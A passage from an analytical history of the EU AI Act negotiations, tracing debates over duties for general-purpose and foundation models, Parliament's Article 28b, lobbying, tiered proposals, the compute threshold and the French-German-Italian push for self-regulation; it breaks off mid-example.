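FLI did not cite tests of how much the models of 2023 added to what a determined person could already find online. Its argument can hold even if those models were not dangerous, but only if there is some reason to expect that later ones will be and a way to recognise them in time.

Opponents compared general-purpose AI to a hammer, arguing that no design can stop a buyer from hitting someone with it. FLI compared it to a gun, arguing that although people pull the trigger, restrictions on making and distributing guns still reduce deaths. The gun is the better comparison if developers can remove or restrict a model's dangerous abilities while keeping it useful. Otherwise, a safety duty is closer to requiring hammers that do not hit hard, since it would make the model less useful.

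This argument supports strict rules for only a few developers. A model that can translate and summarise but knows little about viruses may spread a bias through thousands of products without posing any extreme risk.

### The case for regulating use

Industry associations argued that duties on general-purpose models conflicted with the design of the Act, which regulated AI according to its use. A language model can keep someone from getting a job when it ranks applicants, but it can do almost no harm when it sorts spam. Rules for the technology itself would apply to every use, including those the Commission had deliberately left alone. In September 2022, BSA and other associations said that duties for general-purpose AI would "overturn the Act's risk-based approach". In the November 2023 statement, the associations objected to negotiators' plan to single out models by their capability or "high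 impact", because they saw no clear link between those criteria and the risk of a finished product.

*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) makes a scholarly version of the associations' argument. It acknowledges special rules for high-performance general-purpose models, but for other regulatory aims it recommends focusing on specific tasks until there is more evidence, because harm often arises when people interact with AI and less often during training. France, Germany and Italy relied on the same principle in November 2023.

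The advocates replied in part that some harms, such as those from private data a model has memorised, do not depend on the final use. FLI also pointed out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, so the models are products in their own right. The advocates mostly wanted duties on developers in addition to rules on use, and FLI accepted that downstream companies would still need to deal with the risks of their own applications.

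*The Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023) describes a dilemma for legislators. Treating every large language model as high-risk might hold back AI development in Europe, but treating the models as chatbots would only require their makers to disclose that the answers came from a machine, which does not help users tell true answers from invented ones. This is a good reason to look for rules between the two, though it leaves open what those rules should be.

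A duty on a model applies before anyone knows what customers will do with it, so it imposes certain burdens for uncertain benefits. BSA warned of "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI and expected severe effects on open-source development. GitHub, a code-hosting platform, asked regulators in its *Position Paper AI Act* (2023) to focus on AI systems on the market and leave individual software components alone. According to ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*, a group that included GitHub and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, later raised concerns that the law might treat the research and testing of models as commercial activity.

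The fear about Europe's position had some basis. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint industry statement, put the share of European companies using AI at 8%, against a target of 75% by 2030. But adoption was low before the Act existed, so the figure cannot show that the Act would lower it. The advocates also argued that an exemption would shift the costs to hundreds of small firms rather than remove them, and that each firm would have to check a model whose inner workings it could not see.

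In interviews for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), companies reported more trouble with the overlap between the Act and other rules, such as those for medical devices and machinery, than with the Act itself. This weakens the most pessimistic forecasts about compliance, but it is little help in estimating the cost of duties on model developers, because the overlaps concern particular products.

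The last objection was that nobody yet knew how to measure the risks of these models. The associations wanted any technical threshold to be based on a thorough assessment of the scientific consensus. If legislators chose a poor test, developers would optimise their models to pass it, and the public would be falsely reassured.

Gebru and colleagues agreed with much of this. They wrote that there was no stable standard for evaluating general-purpose AI, and very little agreement on how to evaluate text generation. Even established benchmarks could mislead, since a facial recognition system can score well on average but much worse for racial minorities. The associations might have shared their fear of a "superficial checkbox exercise", but Gebru and colleagues wanted the law to require documentation and broad scrutiny, with researchers and civil society involved and the methods left open to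 revision.

The associations preferred a co-regulatory process, in which companies and experts would help shape the rules. Some governments favoured voluntary codes of conduct, which FLI rejected because companies can leave them, as X (formerly Twitter) had left the EU's code on disinformation. FLI also saw little value in model cards, the short documents in which developers describe their own models, because no outsider checks them.

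A law can set a binding duty and leave the measurement methods to a document that officials can update more easily. The Council had already done something similar when it left the details to an implementing act, though this meant delay.

### Where the advocates disagreed

Safety groups and rights groups were concerned about different harms. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Rights advocates worried that such warnings would draw attention away from people AI was already harming. When the April brief came out, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, credited Gebru with the view that lawmakers should focus on regulation "rather than being distracted by hype". General human rights organisations had still other priorities. In Amnesty International's *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022), a coalition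 reminded ministers that 123 organisations had asked in 2021 for an approach based on fundamental rights.

In January 2024, a month after the political deal, the Brussels think tank CEPS published the most detailed criticism of the concern with extinction, *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress*. The paper argues against longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate policy today. Policymakers normally discount future effects because money has other uses in the meantime and the effects may never happen. According to CEPS, longtermists set the discount rate at zero. Since future people may vastly outnumber those alive now, policy then reduces to preventing the worst case, which longtermists take to be a rogue superintelligence. CEPS objected that longtermists neglect climate change, pandemics and conflict driven by disinformation,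 some of which AI might help to prevent, and that they have no way to weigh survival against education, work or healthy ecosystems.

The criticism confuses two reasons for discounting. A policymaker can value a future life as much as a present one and still multiply each outcome by its probability, so a zero discount rate does not require planning for a single worst case. The criticism also poorly describes the groups that worked on the AI Act. CEPS wrote that longtermists wanted the opposite of an Act with concrete rules, but FLI had drafted concrete rules since 2022 and campaigned in November 2023 to keep them. FLI's warnings about malware and weapons concerned people alive today. CEPS had a better point about attention, because talk of superintelligence can use up the limited time negotiators have for issues such as hiring tools or healthcare.

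The advocates also disagreed about how to define general-purpose AI. Gebru and colleagues praised the Council's broad definition. They wanted the law to cover facial analysis and statistical models that allocate welfare benefits, and warned against rules written only for chatbots. Muller found the same definition vague because it included pattern detection, a core function of almost every AI system, and ended with the words "and others". She concluded that no definition would be legally sound and that general-purpose systems should therefore meet the ordinary high-risk requirements.

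Advocates also disagreed about open source. The Mozilla Foundation had asked the EU in an earlier statement to take account of how open-source projects work, since outsiders can inspect open models and small companies can build on them. Open Future noted in *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) that the April brief, which Mozilla co-wrote, had no separate provisions for open source.

### What both camps asked for

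The April brief had signatories from both sides. AlgorithmWatch signed as an organisation, and Daniel Leufer of Access Now signed as an individual. Other signatories included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, several researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, staff of The Future Society, and Jess Whittlestone, who had co-written the Cambridge submission of 2021. FLI is not on the list. Signing five general principles is weak evidence of agreement about details, but the safety researchers evidently did not see the rights argument as competing with their own.

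Others tried to deal with both sets of risks together. *Governing General Purpose AI*, from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, maps unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. *A law for foundation models*, published by the OECD, recommends tackling existing harms and possible future threats at the same time.

FLI and the authors of the April brief had four demands in common, although they reached them for different reasons:

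- Developers should have binding duties even if they name no purpose for a model.
- They should take responsibility for their training data and design choices.
- They should test and document their models before release.
- People outside the company should have a part in the scrutiny. FLI wanted independent testers, and Gebru and colleagues wanted researchers and civil society to help develop the methods.

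Legislators could accept these arguments for duties on developers without taking a view on extinction risk, but they still had to decide which models to cover. The rights argument applied to any model that many companies might adapt, whatever its size, while the extreme-risk argument supported additional duties only for the most capable ones.

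## Parliament's foundation model rules and the move to tiers in 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the Council was six days from adopting its finished text, and the European Parliament had not yet fixed its position. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from late 2023, reports that ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January, a number no consumer application had reached so quickly. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, wrote in *Byte by byte* (2023) that EU officials and lawmakers already negotiating the Act had to scramble to keep up.

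Until then, advocates had mostly described a small company building a product on someone else's model. But OpenAI trained ChatGPT's model, built the chatbot itself and offered it directly to the public, who used it for whatever they liked. Under the Commission's proposal, OpenAI would have had to do little more than tell people they were talking to a machine. The Council's text would have imposed more requirements, though not immediately, and OpenAI might have avoided them by ruling out high-risk uses.

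Parliament was late partly because its members had disagreed about other parts of the law, but the delay was useful because Parliament could still write rules with ChatGPT in mind. It did not do so at once, and in February 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory complained in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* that Parliament and the Council had both postponed the question of general-purpose AI.

### The pause letter and the reply from Parliament

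On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, who included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which the leading laboratories did not do. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, and also called for new regulators, outside audits, and a way to track highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power.

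FLI's 2022 legal articles covered general-purpose systems of every size. The letter concerned only systems more powerful than the best one on the market, which was closer to the idea behind the later upper tier, but it gave no way to measure how powerful a system was.

Twelve members of the European Parliament (MEPs), including the two rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, answered on 17 April with their own open letter. They distanced themselves from the original letter's more alarmist passages and did not endorse a pause, but agreed that the rapid progress of powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised rules tailored to foundation models within the AI Act, and asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to convene a global summit.

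The rapporteurs circulated a first draft of duties for general-purpose AI in mid-March, about a week before the pause letter came out. The letter may still have helped keep the subject at the top of the agenda. The April brief from the AI Now Institute and others, which asked for duties throughout a model's development, reached the same negotiators in the same weeks, as did a great deal of press coverage of ChatGPT, so these influences can't be separated by their dates.

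A revised draft reported on 24 April separated foundation models from general-purpose AI, according to IAPP's *AI Act sets rules for 'foundational,' 'general purpose' AI models* (2023). It gave foundation models strict duties, including on data governance. Pinsent Masons' *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’* reports that MEPs justified the new rules by citing foundation models' growing importance to downstream products.

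### Article 28b, duty by duty

The two lead committees agreed on their text on 11 May 2023. *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), on the law blog Inside Privacy, calls the foundation model rules perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), an alliance of advertising lawyers.

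The provider of a foundation model had to comply with Article 28b before putting the model on the market. It made no difference whether the provider sold the model alone, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence. The article contained seven duties:

1. **Risks.** The provider had to show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified, reduced and mitigated reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It could do this by involving independent experts, for example, and it had to document the risks that it could not mitigate.
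2. **Data.** It could use only datasets to which it had applied appropriate governance measures, such as checks on the suitability of the sources and on possible biases.
3. **Performance and safety.** The model had to reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (people's ability to correct it), safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider had to test for these extensively during development.
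4. **Energy.** The provider had to apply standards for reducing energy use and waste, once such standards existed, and build in ways to measure and log consumption.
5. **Documentation.** It had to write technical documentation and clear instructions so that companies building on the model could meet their own duties, and keep the documentation for ten years.
6. **Quality management.** It had to set up a system to ensure and document its compliance with the article.
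7. **Registration.** It had to enter the model in the EU database, with details that included its risks, the computing power and time used for training, and its results on benchmarks.

Three more duties covered generative AI, meaning systems intended to produce content such as text, images, audio or video. They applied to providers of the underlying models and to companies that specialised a model for this purpose. Both had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system. They had to train and design the model with adequate safeguards against producing illegal content, without harming freedom of expression. They also had to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

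Article 28b would have been much better for the recruitment-software firm in the earlier example than the Council's text. The maker of the language model would have owed the firm documentation from the day the Act applied, whatever its terms of use said about hiring, because Parliament gave foundation models no exemption like the Council's. The data duty also addressed the complaint that bias enters during training, before anyone chooses a use.

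FLI did not get everything it wanted. The article did not require anyone outside the company to certify the model before release. It mentioned independent experts as an example of a suitable method, so a provider could have argued that its own staff were enough. Most of the duties depended on the words "appropriate" or "reasonably foreseeable", and regulators and standard-setters would have had to decide what these meant for a language model. Parliament did at least want the planned AI Office to bring together measurement and benchmarking authorities to give non-binding guidance on testing the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems.

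*The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, a commentary by the law firm Fieldfisher, called the obligations extremely far-reaching and predicted that models such as GPT-3 or PaLM 2 would probably have to leave the market at once if the text were already in force. This reading is harsh, because a regulator with so many open terms to interpret could have begun with documentation and given providers time to improve their testing. But providers could not have known in advance that a regulator would do this, and the firm was right that the duties applied before release.

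Parliament also placed the article in the part of the law on high-risk systems, although foundation models did not belong to that class. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* attributes several inconsistencies to this choice.

### Pressure on Parliament

In February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of at least 565 meetings between MEPs and business interests on the AI Act. The meetings dealt with the whole Act, from facial recognition to medical devices, and the count was published before Article 28b existed, so it does not measure lobbying over foundation models, though it is often quoted that way. The term "business interests" also covers more than the largest technology companies, including the association of small technology companies that wanted duties on model makers.

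In 2023, corporate interests accounted for 66% of MEPs' meetings on the Act and 86% of those held by senior Commission officials, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) gives the MEPs' figure for 2019 to 2022 as 56%, and reports that the large companies turned to the Commission and national governments after Parliament showed that it meant to regulate foundation models. Meta sent EU governments 134 pages of detailed amendments, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in one day.

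Companies' share of meetings with Parliament rose by ten percentage points, a substantial increase in access, but shares of meetings do not measure what anyone obtained from them. Parliament passed Article 28b by a very wide margin that same year.

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME on 20 June 2023, reported that OpenAI had sought to weaken significant parts of the Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, toured world capitals speaking of the need for global AI regulation. In 2022, OpenAI had repeatedly told European officials that they should not treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. It argued that being capable of a high-risk use does not by itself make a system high-risk. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* adds that Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, and that amendments proposed by OpenAI appeared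 in the text Parliament approved.

OpenAI got its main wish when Parliament did not classify foundation models as high-risk. But Parliament also wrote a separate article with duties on risk, data and testing, which OpenAI had not asked for. MEPs had their own reasons to avoid the high-risk class, because several of its requirements assume that the provider knows the product's purpose. The lobbying probably influenced some of the wording, but it did not exempt developers from the law.

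### Two letters against uniform rules

Open-source developers raised more specific objections than the large companies did. LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes open datasets for training AI, wrote *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* in spring 2023, before the vote. ELLIS, a network of European AI laboratories, and the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 companies, supported the letter. So did Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter, two pioneers of neural networks, and Robin Rombach, a co-developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

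Their argument ran as follows:

1. Outsiders can inspect an open model, find its flaws and develop remedies, so open release improves safety.
2. Small firms can build on open models and need not depend on a few large suppliers.
3. Once someone has released an open model, other people can change it without any formal relationship to the original developer.
4. Rules designed for a company that sells access to a closed model are therefore hard or impossible for an open project to follow, and would leave the market to large firms.

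LAION asked Parliament to exempt open models, where appropriate, from rules meant for closed services, to make requirements proportionate to risk, and to build public supercomputers where researchers could study large models. It objected to treating all foundation models as high-risk, though Article 28b did not quite do that. The strongest point in the argument is still that a duty to keep a model safe throughout its life means little to a research group that can no longer see or change the copies in use. Parliament nonetheless expressly excluded foundation models from its general exemption for open-source components.

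The assumption that openness always lowers risk is weak. Outsiders can study an open model, but they can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Openness probably helps with ordinary flaws such as bias, but it could worsen the extreme risks that safety groups worried about.

On 30 June, two weeks after the vote, more than 150 executives from companies such as Airbus, Siemens, Renault and Heineken signed an open letter against the Parliament's text. Most of these companies would have bought AI models rather than built them. The executives warned that the rules would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty, and objected that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily whatever their use. They wanted the law to set out broad principles and leave the details to a specialised EU body of experts. Tudorache replied that he was convinced the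 signatories had not read the text carefully.

The executives were right that Article 28b applied regardless of use, as it was meant to. But their letter did not address the value-chain argument, which should have mattered to a carmaker that wanted to use someone else's model in a product.

### FLI argued against separate classes

A month after trilogue negotiations began in June, Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, welcomed Article 28b and the clear division of responsibilities in Parliament's text. They asked the negotiators to apply the article to all general-purpose AI systems, not only foundation models. They argued that the narrower scope would distort the market, because a company could avoid the extra requirements by barring others from building on its system and selling only a finished product. European firms would then lose access to the model, and the public would still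 face the risks.

Brakel and Uuk chose a weak example. They classed Anthropic's Claude as outside the foundation model category because the company sold it directly, but GPT-4 as inside. Claude would very likely have been covered, because Parliament's definition depended on whether a model could be adapted to many tasks, and Article 28b also applied to models built into a product. Their worry was better founded as a warning about what industry might ask for. In September, Microsoft (2023) proposed that negotiators delete the Council's Articles 4a to 4c and keep the concept of a foundation model, but only for models "intended to be" adapted and integrated into other applications. That wording would have made the provider's intention the test again and reopened the loophole that Brakel and Uuk feared.

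Their paper also contained several additions to Article 28b:

- Providers would carry out "know your customer" checks, as banks do. They would record what each customer meant to do with the system and how it planned to modify it, and check regularly afterwards. If a customer created a risk, the provider would ask for changes or restrict or withdraw access.
- Providers would need an outside certificate before release, as FLI had proposed in 2022. Auditors would test for dangerous capabilities, including whether the system could help someone build weapons, and would refuse a certificate if the provider had not reduced the risks enough.
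- Systems would keep automatic logs, so that customers could report failures to the provider.
- Providers would tell the AI Office about planned releases, and the Office would arrange access for vetted researchers.

Customer checks address misuse, which product rules handle badly, because a supplier that sells access can see cases that no regulator would notice. But FLI's definition included open-source software, and the developer of a model that anyone can download has no customers to check. Brakel and Uuk did not explain what such a developer should do.

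They also rejected the Council's plan to leave the requirements to implementing acts, because it could delay the rules beyond the two years companies would have to prepare. On competitiveness, they pointed to commercial aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while traffic grew by 5% a year under heavy regulation. The figures show that a strictly regulated industry can grow, but not that regulation caused the growth. The comparison with AI is also limited because every airline passenger understands the dangers of flying.

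The paper contained no compute threshold and no tier for the most capable models. FLI wanted one broad category with strict duties for everyone in it. The paper assumed that almost all providers would be large multinational companies that could manage the costs, but LAION's supporters were a counterexample.

### The Future Society proposed three tiers

The Future Society's blueprint *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, published on 27 September 2023, argued that most definitions did not distinguish between generative AI, foundation models and general-purpose AI. It said that separating the models from the products built on them could let the law give each group duties in proportion to its risk.

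| Tier | Providers at the time | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI systems | More than 400 | The smallest set |
| Type-I general-purpose models | About 14 | A larger part of the full list |
| Type-II general-purpose models, the cutting edge | About 10 | The full list |

Six of the Type-II providers also made Type-I models, so roughly 18 companies would have duties for models. Most of the 400 companies in the lowest tier were building products on other companies' models. The blueprint also proposed measures for open source, combinations of models and the division of duties along the value chain.

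Entry to the model tiers depended on how general a model's capabilities were. The Future Society thought that generality predicted risk quite well, and that regulators could estimate it from the amount of computation used in training. Developers know this amount from the start because computation is one of their main costs. Officials would use this measure, and update its threshold, until someone found a better one.

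A test based on compute also avoids the gaming problem that Brakel and Uuk had described, because a company cannot reduce the computation it has already used to train a model by selling the model differently. Compute is expensive enough that such a test will rarely catch a student project or a small open-source group. This allowed strict rules for some developers while addressing the complaint that uniform rules would crush the others.

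The proposal's drawback was that its strictest duties no longer depended on how widely companies used a model, so it suited the extreme-risk argument better than the common-fault argument.

### The Commission and the Spanish presidency

At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October 2023, the Commission verbally proposed "a two-tier compromise solution". All foundation models would follow best practices such as documentation, source verification and testing. Models with a significant impact would have further obligations, such as evaluation or third-party audits. According to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), sources at the meeting said the threshold was not yet clear but size could be a criterion.

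The proposal came five days after The Future Society's blueprint, too soon to assume that one led to the other. Open Future saw a resemblance to its own July paper on open source, and the legal scholar Philipp Hacker had already proposed a three-layer scheme for foundation models. The Digital Services Act of 2022, which Commission officials had just begun to apply, was also an obvious template. It gives all online platforms basic duties and adds heavier ones for very large platforms. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* identifies that law as the pattern for the final rules.

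A Parliament official told TIME that the Commission also offered the two tiers as an honest broker, because the Council was concerned about how broad Parliament's rules were. The tiers were therefore a concession by Parliament, which accepted lighter duties on most foundation models in exchange for keeping binding duties on a few.

Spain held the Council presidency and shared its own paper with the other governments on 17 October, as Euractiv reported. It had three tiers:

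1. All foundation models would have transparency requirements, including documentation of the model and its training, internal red-teaming (attempts by testers to provoke harmful behaviour) and evaluation on benchmarks.
2. "Very capable" foundation models, identified by the computation used in training, would have additional requirements, including red-teaming by vetted outsiders.
3. Widely used general-purpose systems, identified by their number of registered business or retail users, would form a separate group.

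In *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the European AI Forum accepted tiers in principle but proposed a different boundary. Three companies co-signed the critical statement, including the German model developer Aleph Alpha. Under the proposal, a developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no duties beyond a common minimum. Developers of closed models would face outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards.

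This would have rewarded openness, given outsiders something to examine, and helped companies that wanted to compete with American developers through open models. It shared a weakness with LAION's letter, because a very capable open model would have escaped the outside tests even though its developer could not recall it if someone later found it dangerous.

Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* (2023) reported that agreement on a tiered approach seemed close after the trilogue of 24 October. On 7 November the presidency proposed that the Commission alone should supervise the models, with the power to demand access to them. The Commission would have to use adversarial evaluations for "high-impact" models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The next day the offices of Benifei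 and Tudorache sent other MEPs a first set of criteria for identifying the most powerful models, Euractiv reported. But several governments, including France's and Germany's, had come out against having tiers at all, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* noted before a technical meeting on 14 November.

On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that applied tiers to general-purpose AI and introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risk. The presidency included much of this in the text it sent to the governments' ambassadors on 28 November. In its covering note, the Council of the EU described the provisions as "only very limited obligations". The table compares these provisions with Article 28b.

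| | Article 28b, every foundation model | November text, every GPAI model | November text, added for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify, reduce and mitigate, including risks to rights and democracy | No general duty | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Testing | Extensive testing for performance, safety and other qualities | Evaluation with standardised protocols | No further test named |
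| Training data | Governance measures and checks for bias | Copyright policy and public summary of content | Nothing further |
| Customers | Documentation and instructions | Information on capabilities and limits, subject to trade secrets | Nothing further |
| Cybersecurity | Appropriate level | No duty | Adequate level for the model and its infrastructure |
| Serious incidents | No separate duty | No duty | Track and report to the Commission |
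| Proof of compliance | Quality management system | Code of practice or another adequate method | Code of practice or another adequate method |

Rights groups lost the most in the November text. Article 28b had required every provider to check its data for bias and to reduce risks to fundamental rights. The November text had no equivalent duty for ordinary models, and its definition of systemic risk mentioned national security, public policy and public health but not fundamental rights. Safety groups kept a duty to assess and mitigate risks for the most capable models, though the list of obligations no longer included outside auditors.

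Downstream companies did better, because the information duty applied to every general-purpose model and the presidency kept a version of the Council's old rule for complete systems. If customers could use a general-purpose system directly in at least one high-risk situation, its provider would have to name those uses in the instructions and meet requirements set by a future implementing act. The presidency also asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk.

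### Where the compute threshold came from

The negotiators based the boundary for the upper tier on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. The total is roughly the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the length of training in seconds. If 10,000 chips each average 10^15 operations a second, they take about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and a little under 12 days to reach 10^25.

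*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the suggestion to the "Center for AI Governance", apparently the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. Its only reference for this is a paper on the historical growth of training computation, which does not settle who first proposed a rule. The analysis also quotes a clearer source, a July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI models, whose lead author worked at that centre. That paper suggested, as one simple approach, that any foundation model trained with more than some amount of computation, such as 10^26 FLOP, might have sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

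That is the earliest specific number in this history, though it was an illustration in a general paper, not a proposal for the AI Act. The Cambridge researchers had suggested in 2021 that the EU might one day record training computation, and Parliament's Article 28b would have made developers register it, but neither used computation to decide who had duties. The Future Society's blueprint of September 2023 used it to help decide which models belonged in a tier of the AI Act, and the Spanish presidency did the same in October. On 30 October, President Biden's executive order on AI set the US reporting threshold at 10^26.

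The Spanish text of 28 November used the same figure: a model was presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training had taken more than 10^26 FLOP. A model could also enter the upper tier through its reach, which was presumed if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The AI Office could add other models by decision. A provider whose model met either test had two weeks to notify the Commission and could argue that the model, exceptionally, posed no systemic risk. The reach test adopted the idea behind October's third tier, and for a time the rules reflected the common-fault argument.

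*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the proposed training compute threshold ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP before negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023. Training GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at around 2 × 10^25. The final threshold therefore probably included GPT-4, while 10^26 would probably have left out every model on the market that year.

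The European AI Forum objected that computation has no bearing on risk and indicates only a model's size, not its capability. It partly misunderstood the measure. It defined FLOPS as operations per second, which is a computer's speed rather than the total computation used in training, and associated them with ordinary processors, although developers train large models mainly on graphics chips. Models trained with more computation had also generally been more capable. But the forum was right that a fixed number would need constant updating. Smaller models trained on more and better data were already outperforming larger ones, so a threshold set in 2023 would miss more capable models each year unless someone lowered it.

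On 1 December, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published a compromise with two tiers, as in the Spanish plan, but with entry to the upper tier based on a model's demonstrated effect on society (Stanford CRFM, 2023). The AI Office could measure this effect by the number of paying customers, products built on the model, or people using those products. Companies that built high-risk products would declare which models they used, and officials could count the declarations. The center also estimated the cost of its disclosure rules for all models. It judged that only three items would cost more than a minimal amount (the data sources, the summary of the data, and the risks and their mitigation), but its estimate left out legal staff.

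A test based on customer and user numbers fits the common-fault argument much better than compute does, and it would not penalise a large model that nobody uses. But regulators can count customers and users only after a model is on the market. Anyone worried that a new model might help someone make a weapon needs a test that works before release, and compute was the only candidate whose value the developer already knew.

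## Why France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules

By late October 2023 the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiers for foundation models, but the Spanish presidency needed a deal that enough governments would support. To pass the Council, a law needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47% of the population, but a blocking minority must include at least four states. The three therefore needed only one more government to stop the Act, and an abstention would have counted as a vote against.

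### From Hamburg to the walkout

The French and German cabinets held a joint retreat in Hamburg on 9 and 10 October, a week after the Commission first suggested tiers. On the opening day, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, called on the two countries to secure the best possible conditions for AI developers in the trilogues and warned against rigid rules (*AI Act KI Regulierung nicht KI Blockade werden*, 2023). The German Federal Government's *Discussing global policy and the major issues of tomorrow* reports that Chancellor Olaf Scholz said afterwards that the cabinets had discussed how to speed up European technological sovereignty, with a focus on AI. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* reports that he also said the two countries "don't want to affect the development of models in Europe". President Emmanuel Macron said he did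 not want regulation that would stifle innovation.

On 30 October the three economy ministers, Adolfo Urso of Italy, Robert Habeck of Germany and Bruno Le Maire of France, met in Rome with industry representatives. They had started meeting in this format in Berlin in June, to discuss critical raw materials. In their joint press release, which the Italian Embassy in Paris published under the title *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, the ministers welcomed progress on the AI Act and called for fewer "unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies that would hinder Europe's ability to innovate". They did not mention tiers. The quoted words, including the capital C, also appear in the paper that the three governments circulated nineteen days later, so at least some of its text came from the Rome meeting.

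The talks broke down on 10 November, at a technical meeting on foundation models and general-purpose systems. Parliament's representatives walked out because the Spanish presidency had no clear negotiating mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Tech Policy Press dates the setback to 9 November and places it at the Council's telecommunications working party, where several governments opposed any regulation of foundation models. Parliament has no seat in that working party, so this account probably merges two meetings on consecutive days. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among those who left. He said the following week that when they walked out, he would have given the Act a 0% or 10% chance of passing (IAPP, *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

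France and Germany had led the resistance, with Italy's support. On 15 November the rapporteur, Brando Benifei, suggested that negotiators might break the deadlock by leaving foundation models to a later decision by officials, though he did not want this. The three governments circulated their joint paper on 18 November. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) quotes a Parliament official who called the paper "a declaration of war".

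The Spanish presidency reacted more calmly on the Monday, saying it appreciated the contribution and would keep working towards an agreement. Table.Media judged that binding rules on foundation models would now lack a qualified majority in the Council. TIME reported that the Commission's compromise of 19 November would have added only a non-binding code of conduct for the most powerful models, and that two officials expected the talks to focus on it. The Commission had known about the governments' resistance for at least nine days, so it may well have drafted the compromise before it saw their paper.

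### What the three governments proposed

A non-paper is an informal document that governments circulate to set out a position without committing themselves formally. Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) separates models from general-purpose AI systems. The governments accepted rules for the systems, since customers put these to particular uses. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any two-tier approach, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. This had the following parts:

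- **Codes of conduct.** The codes could follow the principles that the G7 had agreed in its Hiroshima process, a set of voluntary commitments for developers of advanced AI. They could also follow Article 69 of the draft Act, which provided for voluntary codes for systems outside the high-risk class.
- **Model cards.** Developers would have to write a card for each foundation model and make it available. It would contain the information needed to understand how the model worked, what it could do and where its limits lay. The examples were the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming to assess security.
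- **A governance body.** A European authority could help develop guidelines and could check how developers applied the cards.
- **Reporting.** Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make suspected violations public.
- **Sanctions, perhaps later.** There would be none at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the problem, a system of sanctions could follow, after an observation period and an impact assessment.

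The only unconditional duty was to write the model card and make it available. The governance body "could" check the cards and sanctions "could" follow, and the governments did not say how long the observation period would last.

### "Mandatory self-regulation" in practice

The phrase sounds like a contradiction, and the press reported it in different ways. *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on the future of AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report published by Euronews, described commitments that were voluntary but binding on the providers that signed up to them. On that reading, a developer could avoid every obligation by not signing. The non-paper is somewhat stricter because it requires a card for each foundation model, but the governments did not explain whether a developer outside the code would still have to publish one.

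In the earlier example, a recruitment-software firm builds a hiring tool on another company's language model. Suppose that the model gives lower scores to women and its maker has not disclosed this. Under the non-paper, events would probably have gone like this:

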